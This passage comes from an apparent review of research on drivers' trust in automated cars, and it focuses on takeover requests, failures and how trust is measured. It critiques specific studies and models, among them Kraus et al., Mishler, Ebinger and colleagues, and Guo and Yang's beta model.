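Cai and colleagues interpret the longer looks at the tablet as attention moving away from monitoring. But the drivers could equally have been checking on the automation, since they had no side task and the tablet showed the car's own information, including upcoming roadworks and how well the car could perceive its surroundings. The drivers also reported their trust only once, at the end, so the study cannot show whether gaze and trust changed together after a handover. Eight of the 78 effects of trust tested were significant at the 5 per cent level, and about four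 would be expected by chance alone.

### Predicting trust from the body

Ayoub, Avetisian and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures*, tried to estimate drivers' trust without asking them about it. They recruited 74 students for a simulator experiment but lost 15 to faulty sensors and simulator problems. The remaining 59 played Tetris on a tablet while the car drove, and each session was meant to include eight takeover requests.

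In the control group of 16, all eight requests were justified. Another 22 drivers received false alarms at requests 2, 3, 5 and 6. For the other 21, the car missed the hazards at those four points and gave no request. The researchers had warned both of these groups that such errors could happen. Every 25 seconds, a screen prompted participants to rate their trust in the vehicle from 0 to 10.

Average trust was 7.97 in the control group, 7.70 with false alarms and 5.60 with misses. Because false alarms had not significantly lowered trust, Ayoub and colleagues excluded that group from the prediction model, which left 37 drivers who had each given about 60 ratings. They counted a rating of 5 or more as trust and anything lower as distrust, then trained several machine-learning models on heart rate, skin conductance and eye movements from the 25 seconds before each rating.

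The best model, XGBoost, combines many decision trees and was right 81.6 per cent of the time. Its F1 score, which combines the share of trust ratings it found with the share of its "trust" predictions that were correct, was 89.1 per cent. Because there were 1,745 trust ratings and 484 distrust ratings, a program that always guessed "trust" would be right 78.3 per cent of the time and have an F1 score of 87.8 per cent.

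The published precision and recall also imply that the model identified only about 31 per cent of the distrust ratings. When the team trained and tested it on equal numbers of trust and distrust ratings, accuracy was 74.8 per cent against a chance level of 50, so the signals carry some information. Even this accuracy may be inflated, because the paper does not describe keeping each driver's ratings together in either the training or the test data. If a driver's ratings were in both, the model could have learned to recognise individuals.

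The signals may also mean different things in different settings. Higher skin conductance went with higher trust in this study, whereas an earlier study using text chat found the opposite. Ayoub and colleagues suggest that drivers who trusted the car may have enjoyed Tetris more. If so, a model trained on drivers playing Tetris might not work for drivers answering email.

### Why the measures disagree

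*Trust in automated vehicles* argues that many measures of trust are not objective, reliable or valid enough. An objective measure gives the same result whoever does the scoring, a reliable one gives consistent results, and a valid one measures what it is supposed to. Gaze data may not be objective, because researchers decide which areas to group together. Cai and colleagues merged ten areas into four, and another team might have grouped them differently. Side-task scores are objective and can be very reliable, but they are not valid measures of trust if they mostly reflect practice at the task.

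A questionnaire and a record of behaviour can disagree even when both are accurate, because trust does not always lead to reliance. A driver may trust the car and still watch the road because reading makes her carsick. Gaze and questionnaire answers also diverged in an experiment with US Army aviators, covered later. Averaging such results into one trust score would hide their disagreement, which is the most useful part of the data. It is better to report them separately and look for why trust did not lead to reliance.

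### From trust to calibration

The most serious misinterpretation is treating a measure of trust as a measure of calibration. *From Overtrust to Distrust* describes its drivers' trust as calibrated because it rose over the first few requests and then levelled off, with the largest gains among those who began with little. But the study never compared that trust with what the car could do, and trust can be stable while still being too high or too low.

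The narrowing gap between the two groups does not establish calibration either. The researchers split drivers into the groups by their first trust score. Some drivers in the low group will have scored low partly by chance, and their next score would tend to be higher even if their trust had not changed. This effect, regression to the mean, cannot explain why trust rose in both groups, but it can explain part of why the gap narrowed.

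The ratings from Ayoub and colleagues have the same limitation. Drivers rightly trusted the car less when it missed half of the hazards, but their average rating of 5.60 out of 10 does not show whether they still trusted it too much.

In a simulator this is easy to fix, because the researcher programs the car and knows what it will do. Before the next stretch, the researcher could ask, "Of the next ten roadworks, how many will the car get through by itself?" and "When it can't get through, how often will it warn you in time?" The gap between each answer and the programmed rate is a calibration error in percentage points. Asking about ordinary road as well would also measure resolution. An ordinary trust rating is still useful alongside these questions, since people are not always good at estimating frequencies.

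### Measures for three cases

In a laboratory study, the researcher can stop the drive and control what the car does. A full questionnaire, with trust and distrust scored separately, belongs at the start and end. Three single ratings around each handover will capture most of the change in trust: one just before the request, one soon after the takeover, and one after the car has been driving again for a set time. The researcher can ask the two forecasting questions during planned pauses. Gaze and voluntary side-task work can be recorded throughout, and the instructions should let participants choose how much they watch the road. Physiological sensors are worth the trouble only if they are the subject of the study, because Ayoub and colleagues lost a fifth of their participants to equipment faults.

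For a fleet in service, the main evidence has to come from vehicle logs, because operators can't keep interrupting drivers on real roads. The most useful figures are the share of time drivers use automation when it is available and the number of unprompted takeovers per hour of automated driving, broken down by road type and weather. Cars with a driver-facing camera can also record gaze. An occasional three-item questionnaire after a trip would help explain changes in use.

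Comparing trust with the car's capability is harder for a fleet than in a simulator. Logs show how often the car requested a takeover and how often it failed without requesting one. When a driver steps in early, the logs don't show whether the car would have handled the situation. An operator can replay such cases in simulation or have engineers review a sample. Otherwise, frequent takeovers at roadworks could mean either that drivers distrust the car unnecessarily or that they know its limits well.

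A display that adapts to its user needs an estimate of their trust within seconds, so it has to rely mainly on gaze, current use of the automation and side-task activity. Physiological measures are not yet accurate enough to use alone. About half of the distrust warnings from the version of the 2022 model trained on balanced data would be wrong if its error rates stayed the same at the study's actual mix of ratings. Asking the user for an occasional trust rating while the car is driving itself would let the system adjust to that person's habits.

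The display also needs the car's estimate of how well it can handle the road ahead, and it should act only when that estimate and the driver's apparent trust differ widely. In the 2022 experiment, trust was lowest among drivers whose car had missed four of eight hazards. A display that responded to their distrust with reassurance would have made their calibration worse.

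## Testing repeated handovers in one session, and what such tests have found

An experiment on repeated handovers has to separate the effect of a handover on trust from other changes in trust ratings. Trust in a new system tends to rise while the system works well, a person's ratings vary from one to the next, and drivers may answer differently while steering than while the automation is driving. A fall in someone's rating after a takeover request therefore does not show that the request caused it.

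### What the experiment needs

Participants should practise before they give the baseline rating. Someone who has never used an automated car can only rate what they have heard about them, and their opinion may change a lot in the first few minutes. In the first experiment by Kraus et al., average trust rose from 4.59 to 4.96 on a seven-point scale during practice. The later fall after a takeover request was smaller, so without practice the initial rise might have hidden it. Researchers should also report whether the practice included a takeover request.

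Three ratings around each handover capture most of the change in trust, but extra ratings beforehand also show whether trust was already rising or falling. If trust has been climbing by 0.2 points per rating, a fall from 5.5 to 5.3 leaves it 0.4 below where it would have been. The first rating after the takeover is hard to time. In the University of Iowa study *Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control* (full report August 2016), Schwarz, Brown and colleagues found that drivers took control an average of 4.13 seconds after most requests, but often needed more than 20 seconds to return to a normal pattern of looking at the road. A rating in that period may partly reflect the strain of taking over.

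Asking participants about their trust twice, at fixed delays, is a reasonable compromise. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) did this in *How Can I Trust You?*, using the simulator's intercom 10 and 90 seconds after each event.

A comparison group should make the same drive and give the same ratings without any handover. A second comparison group, told at the start that they will drive one stretch by hand, would also be useful, because their ratings would show how much of any fall in trust comes simply from driving by hand. The car should run without errors for as long after the last handover as after the first, and the questions should stay the same throughout. None of the studies below does all of this.

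### Two requests and a malfunction

The first experiment by Kraus et al., published online in 2019, had the most detailed series of ratings. Its 31 participants (average age 24) travelled 37 kilometres of simulated motorway while playing Tetris for a prize. An accident would have reset their score to zero. The car overtook other vehicles by itself, and the simulation paused after each manoeuvre for a short trust questionnaire. Everyone received two takeover requests. For 16 of the participants, the car also malfunctioned about halfway through.

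The table gives average trust on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Rating | What had just happened | No malfunction (15 people) | Malfunction (16 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before practice | Briefing | 4.61 | 4.58 |
| Baseline | Practice drives | 4.88 | 5.04 |
| 1 | Automated overtake | 5.09 | 5.09 |
| 2 | Automated overtake | 5.51 | 5.53 |
| First request | Takeover, then manual driving | 5.21 | 5.35 |
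| 3 | Automated overtake | 5.33 | 5.69 |
| 4 | Overtake, or the malfunction | 5.22 | 5.06 |
| 5 | Automated overtake | 5.49 | 5.74 |
| 6 | Automated overtake | 5.64 | 5.84 |
| 7 | Automated overtake | 5.72 | 5.99 |
| Second request | Takeover, then manual driving | 5.12 | 5.80 |
| Final | Automation in control again | 5.02 | 5.50 |

Across both groups, trust fell from 5.52 before the first request to 5.28 after it, then returned to 5.52 at the next rating. A test for a fall followed by a return was significant (p = .025). The recovery looks less complete in the no-malfunction group, which regained only 0.12 of the 0.30 points it had lost, while the other group ended up higher than before. Both groups had experienced the same events up to then, so this difference is presumably chance variation between groups of only 15 or 16 people.

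Some of the 0.24-point dip may come from manual driving itself. Participants gave that rating while driving manually, and no group drove manually without a takeover request.

The malfunction had a larger effect. Trust fell from 5.69 to 5.06, then returned to 5.74 at the next rating. In the comparison group, whose car had just overtaken normally, trust also fell, from 5.33 to 5.22. Kraus et al. suggest that people became more critical at that point because the questionnaire was longer, with extra questions about the car's reliability, predictability and competence. Subtracting the comparison group's 0.11-point drop leaves a fall of about 0.5 points due to the malfunction.

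By the seventh overtake, the groups did not differ significantly (p = .449), and the malfunction group's average was slightly higher. This is weak evidence that the malfunction did no lasting harm. With so few people, the experiment had a good chance of detecting a lasting difference only if it was about as large as one standard deviation. The malfunction was also mild. In the practice version, the car gave a visual and an audible signal, slowed down and stopped at the roadside. Everyone had seen that happen before the baseline rating. (In a second experiment, people who had learned about malfunctions in advance showed no significant dip.)

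After the second request, trust fell in both groups and was still falling at the final rating. The downward trend was significant in each group (p = .007). Kraus et al. took this as a sign of more permanent damage, but left open whether trust would have recovered with more time. Once the car was driving again, they collected five ratings after the first request but only one after the second. That rating also came with the longer questionnaire, which seems to have lowered the no-malfunction group's trust earlier in the drive.

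Other studies give little reason to think that each request lowers trust further. Among the 26 students in *From Overtrust to Distrust*, trust rose over the first three of four requests. To find out whether a second request really lowers trust more than the first, researchers would have to repeat the Ulm experiment with five more overtakes at the end.

### Whether a request costs as much trust as a failure

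For *Whose Drive Is It Anyway?*, Mishler (2019) ran a larger experiment that included a group with no handover. The participants, 122 undergraduates with an average age just under 20, completed seven short drives at a desktop simulator. They kept their hands on the wheel and their feet on the pedals, as a Level 2 system requires, so the handovers differed somewhat from those in conditional automation. Practice included one takeover request on a clear road.

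The car made no mistakes in the first three drives. At the end of the fourth, roadworks blocked its lane. For 38 participants, the car steered round the roadworks. For 42, it beeped three times about six seconds before it would have crashed. For the other 42, it carried on towards the roadworks without a warning. Participants answered the trust questionnaire immediately after every drive, including this one.

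Trust was lower after a request (p = .003) or a failure (p < .001) than after faultless driving. Although 98 per cent of drivers avoided a crash after a request and only 38 per cent did after a failure, trust did not differ significantly between the two (p = .229). This could be read as people losing trust after a correct handover as if it were an error.

Mishler's results don't show whether failures damaged trust more than requests did. The test statistics imply that trust was about 0.67 standard deviations lower in the request group than in the group with faultless driving, and about 0.93 lower in the failure group. Failure therefore lowered trust by roughly 0.26 standard deviations more than requests did, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.17 less to 0.70 more. Failures may have been no worse for trust than requests, or about twice as bad. Mishler also ran an equivalence test,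 which looks for evidence that two groups are practically the same, and could not conclude that they were.

The study was too small to settle the question. Its planning simulations gave about a 50 per cent chance of detecting an overall effect of error type with 120 people. If the true gap between two of the types were the one observed, the chance of detecting it would be about 23 per cent. The results do suggest that any extra damage to trust from a failure was brief, because the two groups' average trust over drives four to seven was very close (p = .830).

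Students whose trust fell after a request weren't necessarily punishing the car for it either. The car had dealt with every hazard in the previous three drives, so they had good reason to think it less capable when it left the roadworks to them. They also had reason to think it better at giving warnings, but a questionnaire largely about whether the system is competent and dependable would mostly measure the first change. If anything is puzzling, it is that a failure, which offers no such reassurance about warnings, did not lower trust by clearly more than the request did.

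Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes*, found the difference that Mishler did not. Their 50 participants, whose average age was 26, each made four drives of about five minutes in varying order. In every drive, the car at some point began to follow the vehicle in front too closely. In two of the drives a message told the driver to brake, and in the other two the driver had to notice the problem unaided. Trust averaged 4.66 out of 7 after errors with a warning and 3.90 after errors without one. The gap was 1.07 points in light traffic and 0.46 in heavy traffic.

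Each participant experienced both kinds of error and so served as their own comparison. This makes the experiment more sensitive than Mishler's, although it may also have encouraged participants to contrast the two. The trust score averaged three answers, about whether participants understood the system, agreed with its decisions and found it trustworthy, so a warning could easily raise the score by improving understanding without affecting trust.

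Still, the car was at fault in all four drives, and people thought better of it when it warned them, which suggests that they do not treat a warning and a silent failure alike. But trust fell despite the warning. Over the whole session, the share of participants who agreed they would feel safe in an automated car dropped from 74 to 28 per cent.

*Under pressure*, a 2023 simulator study of a ransomware attack and a screen failure in an automated car, found no significant difference in trust between silent and explicit failures (p = .418), so not every comparison favours warnings. Drivers who had not taken back control after the failure reported more trust than those who had. Together, the three studies suggest that a takeover request usually lowers trust somewhat, and probably less than a silent failure does, but nobody has yet measured the difference precisely.

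### How quickly trust comes back

Trust in Mishler's car recovered slowly. After the fourth drive, participants had three more error-free drives of five or six minutes each. Their trust rose mostly during the first of these, then levelled off at about where it had been after practice, which was below its level just before the critical event. Mishler combined the request and failure groups for this analysis, so it does not show whether trust recovers faster after a request than after a failure.

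Trust recovered faster in the experiment by Ebinger and colleagues, even though the failure was alarming. Forty drivers watched YouTube videos on a tablet while the car drove itself along a motorway. During the last of three 15-minute drives, the car twice swerved hard towards the middle lane for about 20 seconds. This happened early in the drive for half the participants and late for the rest. In the early group, trust fell after the first swerve, was already rising 10 seconds after the second one ended, and had fully recovered by the end of the drive.

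Part of the explanation may be that the participants were answering different questions. Mishler asked them to rate the system across all the drives, while Ebinger and colleagues asked how much they trusted it at that moment. Someone rating all the drives together will count the failure against the car for the rest of the session, so one error-free drive should shift the rating only a little.

Answers can change even faster when the question is about a single situation. In *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021) showed 42 students short videos of automated driving over Zoom. The students did not drive. Each video paused while they said whether they would like to take over, and then showed whether the car handled the situation. The first ten videos were all successes for half of the students, to make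 them trust the car too much, and all failures for the other half, to make them trust it too little. Another 20 videos followed, with one, four or six failures (success rates of 95, 80 and 70 per cent). Every student completed all three versions, two days apart.

After each of the last 20 videos, students rated statements such as "I trust the automation in this situation". Their trust dropped sharply at a failure and rebounded at the next success, even after two or three failures in a row. Trust also closely followed the car's overall success rate, whichever start they had been given. Students who had just seen ten failures rated their trust between 1.6 and 1.8 out of 7 on average, and between 3.3 and 3.9 one video later.

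Such a rapid rebound may be weak evidence of trust in the car as a whole, because agreeing with a statement like "The AV reacted appropriately to the environment" is close to saying that the last video went well. Ayoub and colleagues also report that students needed about four videos to adjust after a bad start and about two after a good one. But they took these figures from curves in which each point was averaged with its neighbours over five videos, which is too coarse to support a difference of two videos.

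The students' takeover choices followed a different pattern from their trust ratings. The choices depended on whether the first ten videos had shown successes or failures, but not significantly on how reliable the car was afterwards. One of the two measures was the share of videos in which a student's first choice matched what the car could do. This measures foresight as well as trust, and the weather helped students predict the outcome, because all the failures but few of the successes happened in bad weather. Even so, the result suggests that ratings alone are not enough to show that trust has recovered, because first impressions may continue to affect what people do after their ratings have caught up with the car's performance.

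Experimenters studying how trust recovers should ask participants both how much they trust the system at that moment and how much they trust it overall, and should specify in advance which measure they will use to judge recovery. A single session also can't show how trust changes between drives. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (2026) found that trust fell slightly between its five driving sessions.

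### Studies that found no loss of trust

Gold, Körber and colleagues (2015), in *Trust in Automation – Before and After the Experience of Take-over Scenarios*, tested 72 people aged 19 to 79 on a simulated three-lane motorway at 120 km/h. Each driver had to take over three times when the car reached a system limit. Participants reported more trust in the car after the drive than before it, but gave lower ratings of how much safety it added.

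This is consistent with the dips described above because, as Mishler and Chen (2020) point out in *The rise, fall, and repair of trust for automated driving systems*, a before-and-after comparison cannot show growth and decline in between. In Ulm, the first and last ratings alone would have shown only a rise in both groups.

*Effects of Take-Over Requests and Cultural Background on Automation Trust* (Hergeth, Lorenz and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment with 80 German and Chinese drivers. Take-over requests lowered trust only temporarily, and trust was higher after the experiment than before it. This net gain does not show that the requests were harmless, because without a group that drove for the same time and received no requests, it is impossible to tell whether trust would have risen further.

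The Iowa study collected many more ratings than Gold and colleagues did and still found no general dip in trust. Twenty drivers made two half-hour trips in a simulator that moved to imitate the forces of driving. On one trip, the car handled roadworks, missing lane markings and a sharp bend by itself, and asked the driver to take over only for a slow vehicle and for the motorway exit. On the other, it asked the driver to take over for all five. Schwarz and colleagues had expected the extra requests, at least three per trip, to damage trust.

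Drivers rated how comfortable they felt, as a simple stand-in for trust, 18 times including practice. Some were comfortable from the start, some became comfortable after a few ratings, and others grew more comfortable gradually over the whole session. Only one driver's comfort declined over a run of ratings. In questionnaires after each trip, neither the car's capability nor the order of the trips significantly affected comfort.

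Twenty people are too few to rule out a modest effect. A brief effect would also have been almost impossible to detect, because the researchers collected the ratings between events, when nothing related to a takeover was happening. If trust dips for a minute or two after a request, as it did in Ulm, such ratings will record only the levels before the dip and after the recovery.

The drivers' behaviour is also only limited evidence that they still trusted the car. They gave control back an average of 5.31 seconds after automation became available again, but this average excludes delays longer than 20 seconds, so it may leave out the drivers who had lost trust.

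The timing of trust ratings can reverse a result. Ebinger and colleagues discuss two earlier studies, neither about driving, that disagreed on whether early or late failures damage trust more. One measured trust only at the end, when a late failure was still fresh in people's minds, and found late failures worse. The other added up changes in trust during the session and found early failures worse. With that method, an early failure can produce more low scores because more of the session remains after it.

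Ebinger and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing trust ratings from before and after the failure. Trust fell by 31 per cent after an early failure and by 35 per cent after a late one, but the difference was not significant (p = .629). With 20 people in each group, the true difference could still be anywhere from about 12 percentage points in one direction to 19 in the other.

### Other reasons why the results differ

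Severity explains some of the variation. In Ulm, average trust fell by about 4 per cent after the first request and by about 11 per cent after the malfunction, when the car stopped at the roadside. In the experiment by Ebinger and colleagues, it fell by about a third when the car swerved. These percentages are only a rough guide because the studies used different questions. Severity does not explain all of the variation, because 26 of the 42 people in Mishler's failure group crashed, yet the group's trust was not clearly lower than that of the people who heard three beeps.

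Practice may matter more than most researchers acknowledge. In Ulm, participants experienced both a takeover request and a malfunction before the baseline rating. Mishler, Schwarz and colleagues, and Correa-Jullian and colleagues also included takeover requests in the practice. The first request measured in these studies was therefore at least the participants' second. Ayoub and colleagues cite work by Hergeth in which the first request strongly reduced trust. If that is typical, much of the loss may happen during practice, before measurement begins, and a buyer who has never practised could react more strongly than any of these participants.

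Most of the participants were also young. The average age was 26 or below in Ulm, in Mishler's experiment, in the video study and in Correa-Jullian and colleagues' study. In the study by Gold and colleagues it was 45, and older participants rated the automation more positively than younger ones, which may be one reason why trust rose overall in that study. The study does not show that older people lose less trust after a takeover request, because that would require ratings before and after each takeover. The Iowa study found no significant effect of age on comfort, but its oldest drivers were about 55.

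Drivers in a simulator risk almost nothing, so their trust ratings may not involve much of the vulnerability that the word "trust" implies. Ebinger and colleagues tried to add risk in their second drive, which had heavy rain, poor visibility and slight swerves, and participants believed that half of their payment depended on how well they drove. Average trust was 3.77 out of 7, compared with 5.72 in the first drive, which was sunny and uneventful. Drivers also took control more often, 3.3 times on average instead of 1.3, and spent less of their time looking at the videos.

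The difference of nearly two points is larger than any dip in the Ulm experiment. The higher stakes explain only part of it, because swerving in the rain is also evidence that the car drives badly. Still, it suggests that trust measured in comfortable conditions may be a poor guide to trust in bad ones. On a real road, a takeover request in heavy rain could reduce trust more than these experiments indicate, and drivers may be slower to look away from the road afterwards.

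## Putting numbers on the rise and fall of trust

Three trust ratings are enough to calculate how far trust fell at a handover and how much of the lost trust came back. Researchers also use computer models to try to predict the next rating, or to estimate trust when nobody has asked for a rating.

### Drop, recovery and area

With only two trust ratings after an event, the simplest measures are the drop at the first rating and the share of that drop recovered by the second. The area under the trust curve also reflects how long a dip lasts. The area lost lies between the curve and a flat line at the level of trust before the event.

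The table gives these scores for average ratings from the first Ulm experiment. Every participant received two takeover requests, and about half also had a malfunction between them.

| Event | Before | After | Next rating | Drop | Share recovered | Area lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction (16 people) | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 | 0.63 | All | 0.61 |
| First request, no-malfunction group (15 people) | 5.51 | 5.21 | 5.33 | 0.30 | 40% | 0.39 |
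| Second request, same group | 5.72 | 5.12 | 5.02 | 0.60 | None | 0.95 |

After the second request, the two ratings were 0.60 and 0.70 below the starting point. Trust averaged 0.30 below the starting point over the first interval and 0.65 below it over the second, for a total lost area of 0.95. The drops after the malfunction and the second request were almost the same size, but the area lost is larger for the second request because trust had not begun to recover. This calculation treats the intervals between ratings as equal, but a researcher who knows the times should use minutes.

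The drop after the second request would be 0.70 if measured to the lowest rating instead, and it might have grown further if the researchers had kept asking for ratings. Researchers should report which method they use.

A report of how much trust was lost or recovered should state the baseline. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a robot on a construction task succeeded, then failed, then apologised with a sad face. Average trust was 65.3 at the start, 76.5 after the success, 57.0 after the failure and 65.6 after the apology. The paper reports that the apology repaired 44 per cent of the loss, measured from the peak. Measured from the start, trust fell by only 8.3 points and recovered completely.

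The total area under the trust curve is a poor measure of damage because it depends on how much people trusted the system to begin with. In the Ulm study, the area from the baseline to the seventh overtake, divided by the number of intervals, was 5.48 for the group whose car malfunctioned and 5.35 for the other group. The first group's figure was higher because its trust started 0.16 points higher, not because the malfunction raised trust.

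All of these scores are averages from groups of 15 or 16 people, and averages hide differences between people. An average drop of 0.30 among 15 people could mean that everyone's trust fell by 0.30 points, or that three people's trust fell by 1.5 points each and the other twelve people's didn't change. A designer would respond differently to the two cases. Researchers should therefore calculate the drop for each person and report how many people's trust fell. The share recovered is less reliable for individuals, because dividing by a tiny drop can give a huge percentage.

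### A model that counts successes and failures

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, proposed a model that predicts trust from a record of the system's successes and failures. It describes trust with a beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers. The first, a, is the weight of a person's good experience with the system, and the second, b, is the weight of their bad experience. Predicted trust is the average of the distribution:

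trust = a / (a + b)

Each success adds a fixed weight to a, and each failure adds a fixed weight to b. The failure weight is usually larger, because people tend to react more strongly to failures than to successes. Suppose a person starts with a = 10 and b = 5, each success adds 1 to a, and each failure adds 3 to b.

| Event | a | b | Predicted trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 5 | 0.67 |
| One failure | 10 | 8 | 0.56 |
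| Six successes | 16 | 8 | 0.67 |
| Second failure | 16 | 11 | 0.59 |
| Six more successes | 22 | 11 | 0.67 |

The first failure lowers trust by 0.11 and the second by 0.07. Later failures lower trust by less because the person has more experience by then. Each success also raises trust by less as experience builds up, so recovery takes six successes both times. The number of successes needed to offset one failure is the failure weight divided by the success weight, multiplied by trust / (1 − trust). At a trust level of 0.90, this person would need 27 successes.

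The model also implies that trust can settle at the wrong level. If the system succeeds 90 per cent of the time, this person's trust will settle at 0.75, since 0.9 × 1 / (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3) = 0.75. If trust means the success rate the person expects, it will stay 15 percentage points too low however long they use the system. Only someone who gives successes and failures equal weight ends up at 0.90.

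Some evidence from driving suggests that later failures reduce trust less than earlier ones. In *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (Liu, Akash and colleagues, 2021), people watched recordings of a Level 2 car at ten junctions and pressed the space bar if they wanted to take over. In one version, which 27 people saw, the car braked late and hard at the sixth and tenth junctions. Trust fell much further after the first failure than after the second. It also recovered more slowly after the first failure than it had grown at the start.

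The takeover requests in Ulm followed a different pattern. In the beta model, the drop is proportional to trust just before the failure. On a scale from 0 to 1, trust in the no-malfunction group was 0.75 before the first request and 0.79 before the second. The second drop should therefore have been at most 5 per cent larger, and the successful overtakes in between should have made it smaller. Instead, the drop doubled from 0.30 to 0.60. In the malfunction group, it hardly changed, from 0.18 to 0.19. With so few people, chance could explain much of this, but the mismatch is a reason to test the model on takeover requests before relying on it in such cases.

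Guo and Yang tested their model on 39 people from an earlier experiment with four simulated drones. The drones detected threats with 70, 80 or 90 per cent reliability, and participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. For each person, Guo and Yang started with weights typical of the other 38, then adjusted them to fit that person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating afterwards.

Guo and Yang's model had an average error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for Lee and Moray's 1992 time-series model and 0.139 for OPTIMo, which Xu and Dudek published in 2015. The comparison is not entirely fair to the older models, because Guo and Yang left out those models' inputs about what people did, such as when they intervened. Guo and Yang also did not compare their model with the simplest prediction, that trust stays at the last reported rating.

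An error of 0.072 is about 7 points out of 100. On the same scale, trust fell 5 points after the first request in Ulm and about 10 after the malfunction. A model could therefore estimate a person's general level of trust quite well and still miss the dip at a handover.

### Models whose rules change

A state-space model stores a current value, in this case trust, and updates it at every step. The simplest version is

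next trust = A × current trust + B × performance + G

A is the share of current trust that carries over, B is the effect of the system's performance, and G is a constant. With only one set of values for these, the model has to treat good and bad performance as having equal and opposite effects on trust. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (Williams, Chapman and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by letting the values change with the person's trust and the system's performance.

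Their model has six modes, one for each combination of performance (above or below a threshold) and trust (near the top of the scale, near the bottom or in between). The modes for the top and bottom keep predictions between 0 and 100 per cent. Each covers only a tenth of a percentage point of the scale, so in practice the model has one rule for good performance and another for bad.

An invented example shows how two rules can make trust fall faster than it recovers. Suppose that bad performance moves trust towards 40, closing 10 per cent of the gap at each step, while good performance moves it towards 80, closing only 2 per cent. Starting from 70, five steps of bad performance bring trust down to about 58. It then takes 40 steps of good performance to return to 70. Unlike in the beta model, a bad spell that starts from 70 has the same effect on the hundredth occasion as on the first.

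Williams and colleagues used data from an experiment in which 51 people supervised a simulated robot swarm searching for 30 survivors. Participants could adjust how widely the robots spread out, and they reported changes in their trust in steps of 5 percentage points. The simulation paused if they had reported nothing for 45 seconds. The researchers fitted the model to each person's first full session and tested it on the second.

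Williams and colleagues compared a separate model for each person, a single model for everyone, and one model for each of three groups. On the test sessions, the single model had a larger maximum error than the individual or group models, and two of the three group models did better than the individual ones. Williams and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because some people responded differently in their second session and a model tailored to the first was too specific. That is plausible, but the maximum error is a weak basis for comparison. One of the groups seems to have had only four members, and four people are less likely than fifty to include someone whom the model fits very badly.

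In the "pessimistic" group, about a third of the participants, the fitted value of B is negative under both rules, so better recent performance lowers predicted trust when everything else is equal. This is probably because the performance measure, which was based on how fast the swarm was finding survivors, missed what these people cared about.

Models of this kind can also predict what people do. Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, used separate equations for trust, perceived risk and mental workload. In their model, each driver has a personal threshold for each of the three, and uses the automation when trust is above its threshold, perceived risk is below its threshold, or workload is above its threshold. A busy driver may therefore leave the car in control without trusting it much.

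The researchers fitted the model to 16 people in a Level 3 simulator, who could switch the automation on and off as they liked. For most of them, trust, perceived risk or both determined use. Workload mattered for only one person, perhaps because the participants had no side task. The model needs only about eight minutes of driving data from one person, but the researchers fitted and checked it on the same drive, so the results show only how well it describes behaviour, without testing its predictions.

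### Sorting people by pattern

Guo and Yang noticed that their beta model fitted some people much better than others. They used k-means clustering, which groups people with similar scores, to sort the 39 participants by their average trust and the model's error for each person. They called the largest group Bayesian decision makers, because their trust changed much as the model predicted. The other two groups were the disbelievers, who had little trust throughout, and the oscillators, whose trust swung up and down.

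In this scheme, an oscillator is essentially someone whose trust the model predicts badly. The label does not show that the person's trust is poorly calibrated, because they may have good reasons for changing their mind. For example, the model counts a false alarm and a missed threat as the same kind of failure, so someone who reacts much more strongly to misses could look erratic.

The same three groups appeared in a larger study, *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (Chung and Yang, 2024). Its 130 participants tracked a moving target while an automated detector, 62 to 70 per cent reliable, looked for threats. Of the participants, 91 (70 per cent) were Bayesian decision makers, 25 (19 per cent) were disbelievers and 14 (11 per cent) were oscillators.

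The disbelievers checked the detector's answer themselves on 78 per cent of trials, compared with 51 per cent for the Bayesian decision makers, but their detection scores were no better. Because checking took them away from the tracking task, their total score was about 11 per cent lower. The oscillators' ratings swung widely, but they followed the detector without checking 40 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for the Bayesian decision makers.

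The weights fitted to each group are a reason not to treat the beta model as a law of psychology. Among the Bayesian decision makers, a success counted for 2.21 on average and a failure for 1.88, so failures do not always get the larger weight. For disbelievers, a success counted for 0.43 and a failure for 6.48. The Bayesian decision makers also had very large starting values, averaging 232 for a and 128 for b. At those values, one failure lowers trust by about a third of a point out of 100, and one success raises it by about a fifth of a point. The failure has the larger effect despite its smaller weight because trust starts above the middle of the scale. The model may fit this group well largely because their ratings hardly moved.

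Chung and Yang also tried to predict a person's type from a questionnaire. Seven of the 28 traits they measured differed between the groups, while chance alone would produce one or two differences. Disbelievers tended to be more neurotic and to expect less of automation, while oscillators were more extraverted and in a more positive mood. A decision tree using the seven traits was right 70 per cent of the time, which is no better than guessing "Bayesian decision maker" for everyone.

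Even the 70.0 per cent score may be too high, because it may include people whose data trained the tree. The researchers set aside a fifth of the sample, or 26 people, to test the tree, but no whole number out of 26 gives 70.0 per cent. The published results do fit the full sample of 130 exactly, with 91 people labelled correctly, including 22 of the 25 disbelievers and all 14 oscillators. If the score does come from the full sample, the tree mislabelled 36 of the 91 Bayesian decision makers, so a company that used it to pick out unusual users would raise about as many false alarms as correct ones.

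The groups are less clear in driving. In *Building Trust Profiles in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Avetisyan, Ayoub and colleagues (2023) used clustering to sort 70 students into 31 believers (44 per cent), 23 oscillators (33 per cent) and 16 disbelievers (23 per cent). The students came from an experiment in which some cars gave false alarms or missed hazards, the same design as in Ayoub and colleagues' test of physiological measures.

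This does not mean that oscillators are three times as common among drivers, because Avetisyan and colleagues were not measuring the same thing. They sorted people on 48 features, including personality, emotions and whether their car had made errors. Their model then predicted a driver's type with an F1 score of 0.90, but it used the same features that had defined the types. The most important feature was which version of the car the student had driven, so the types partly describe the car.

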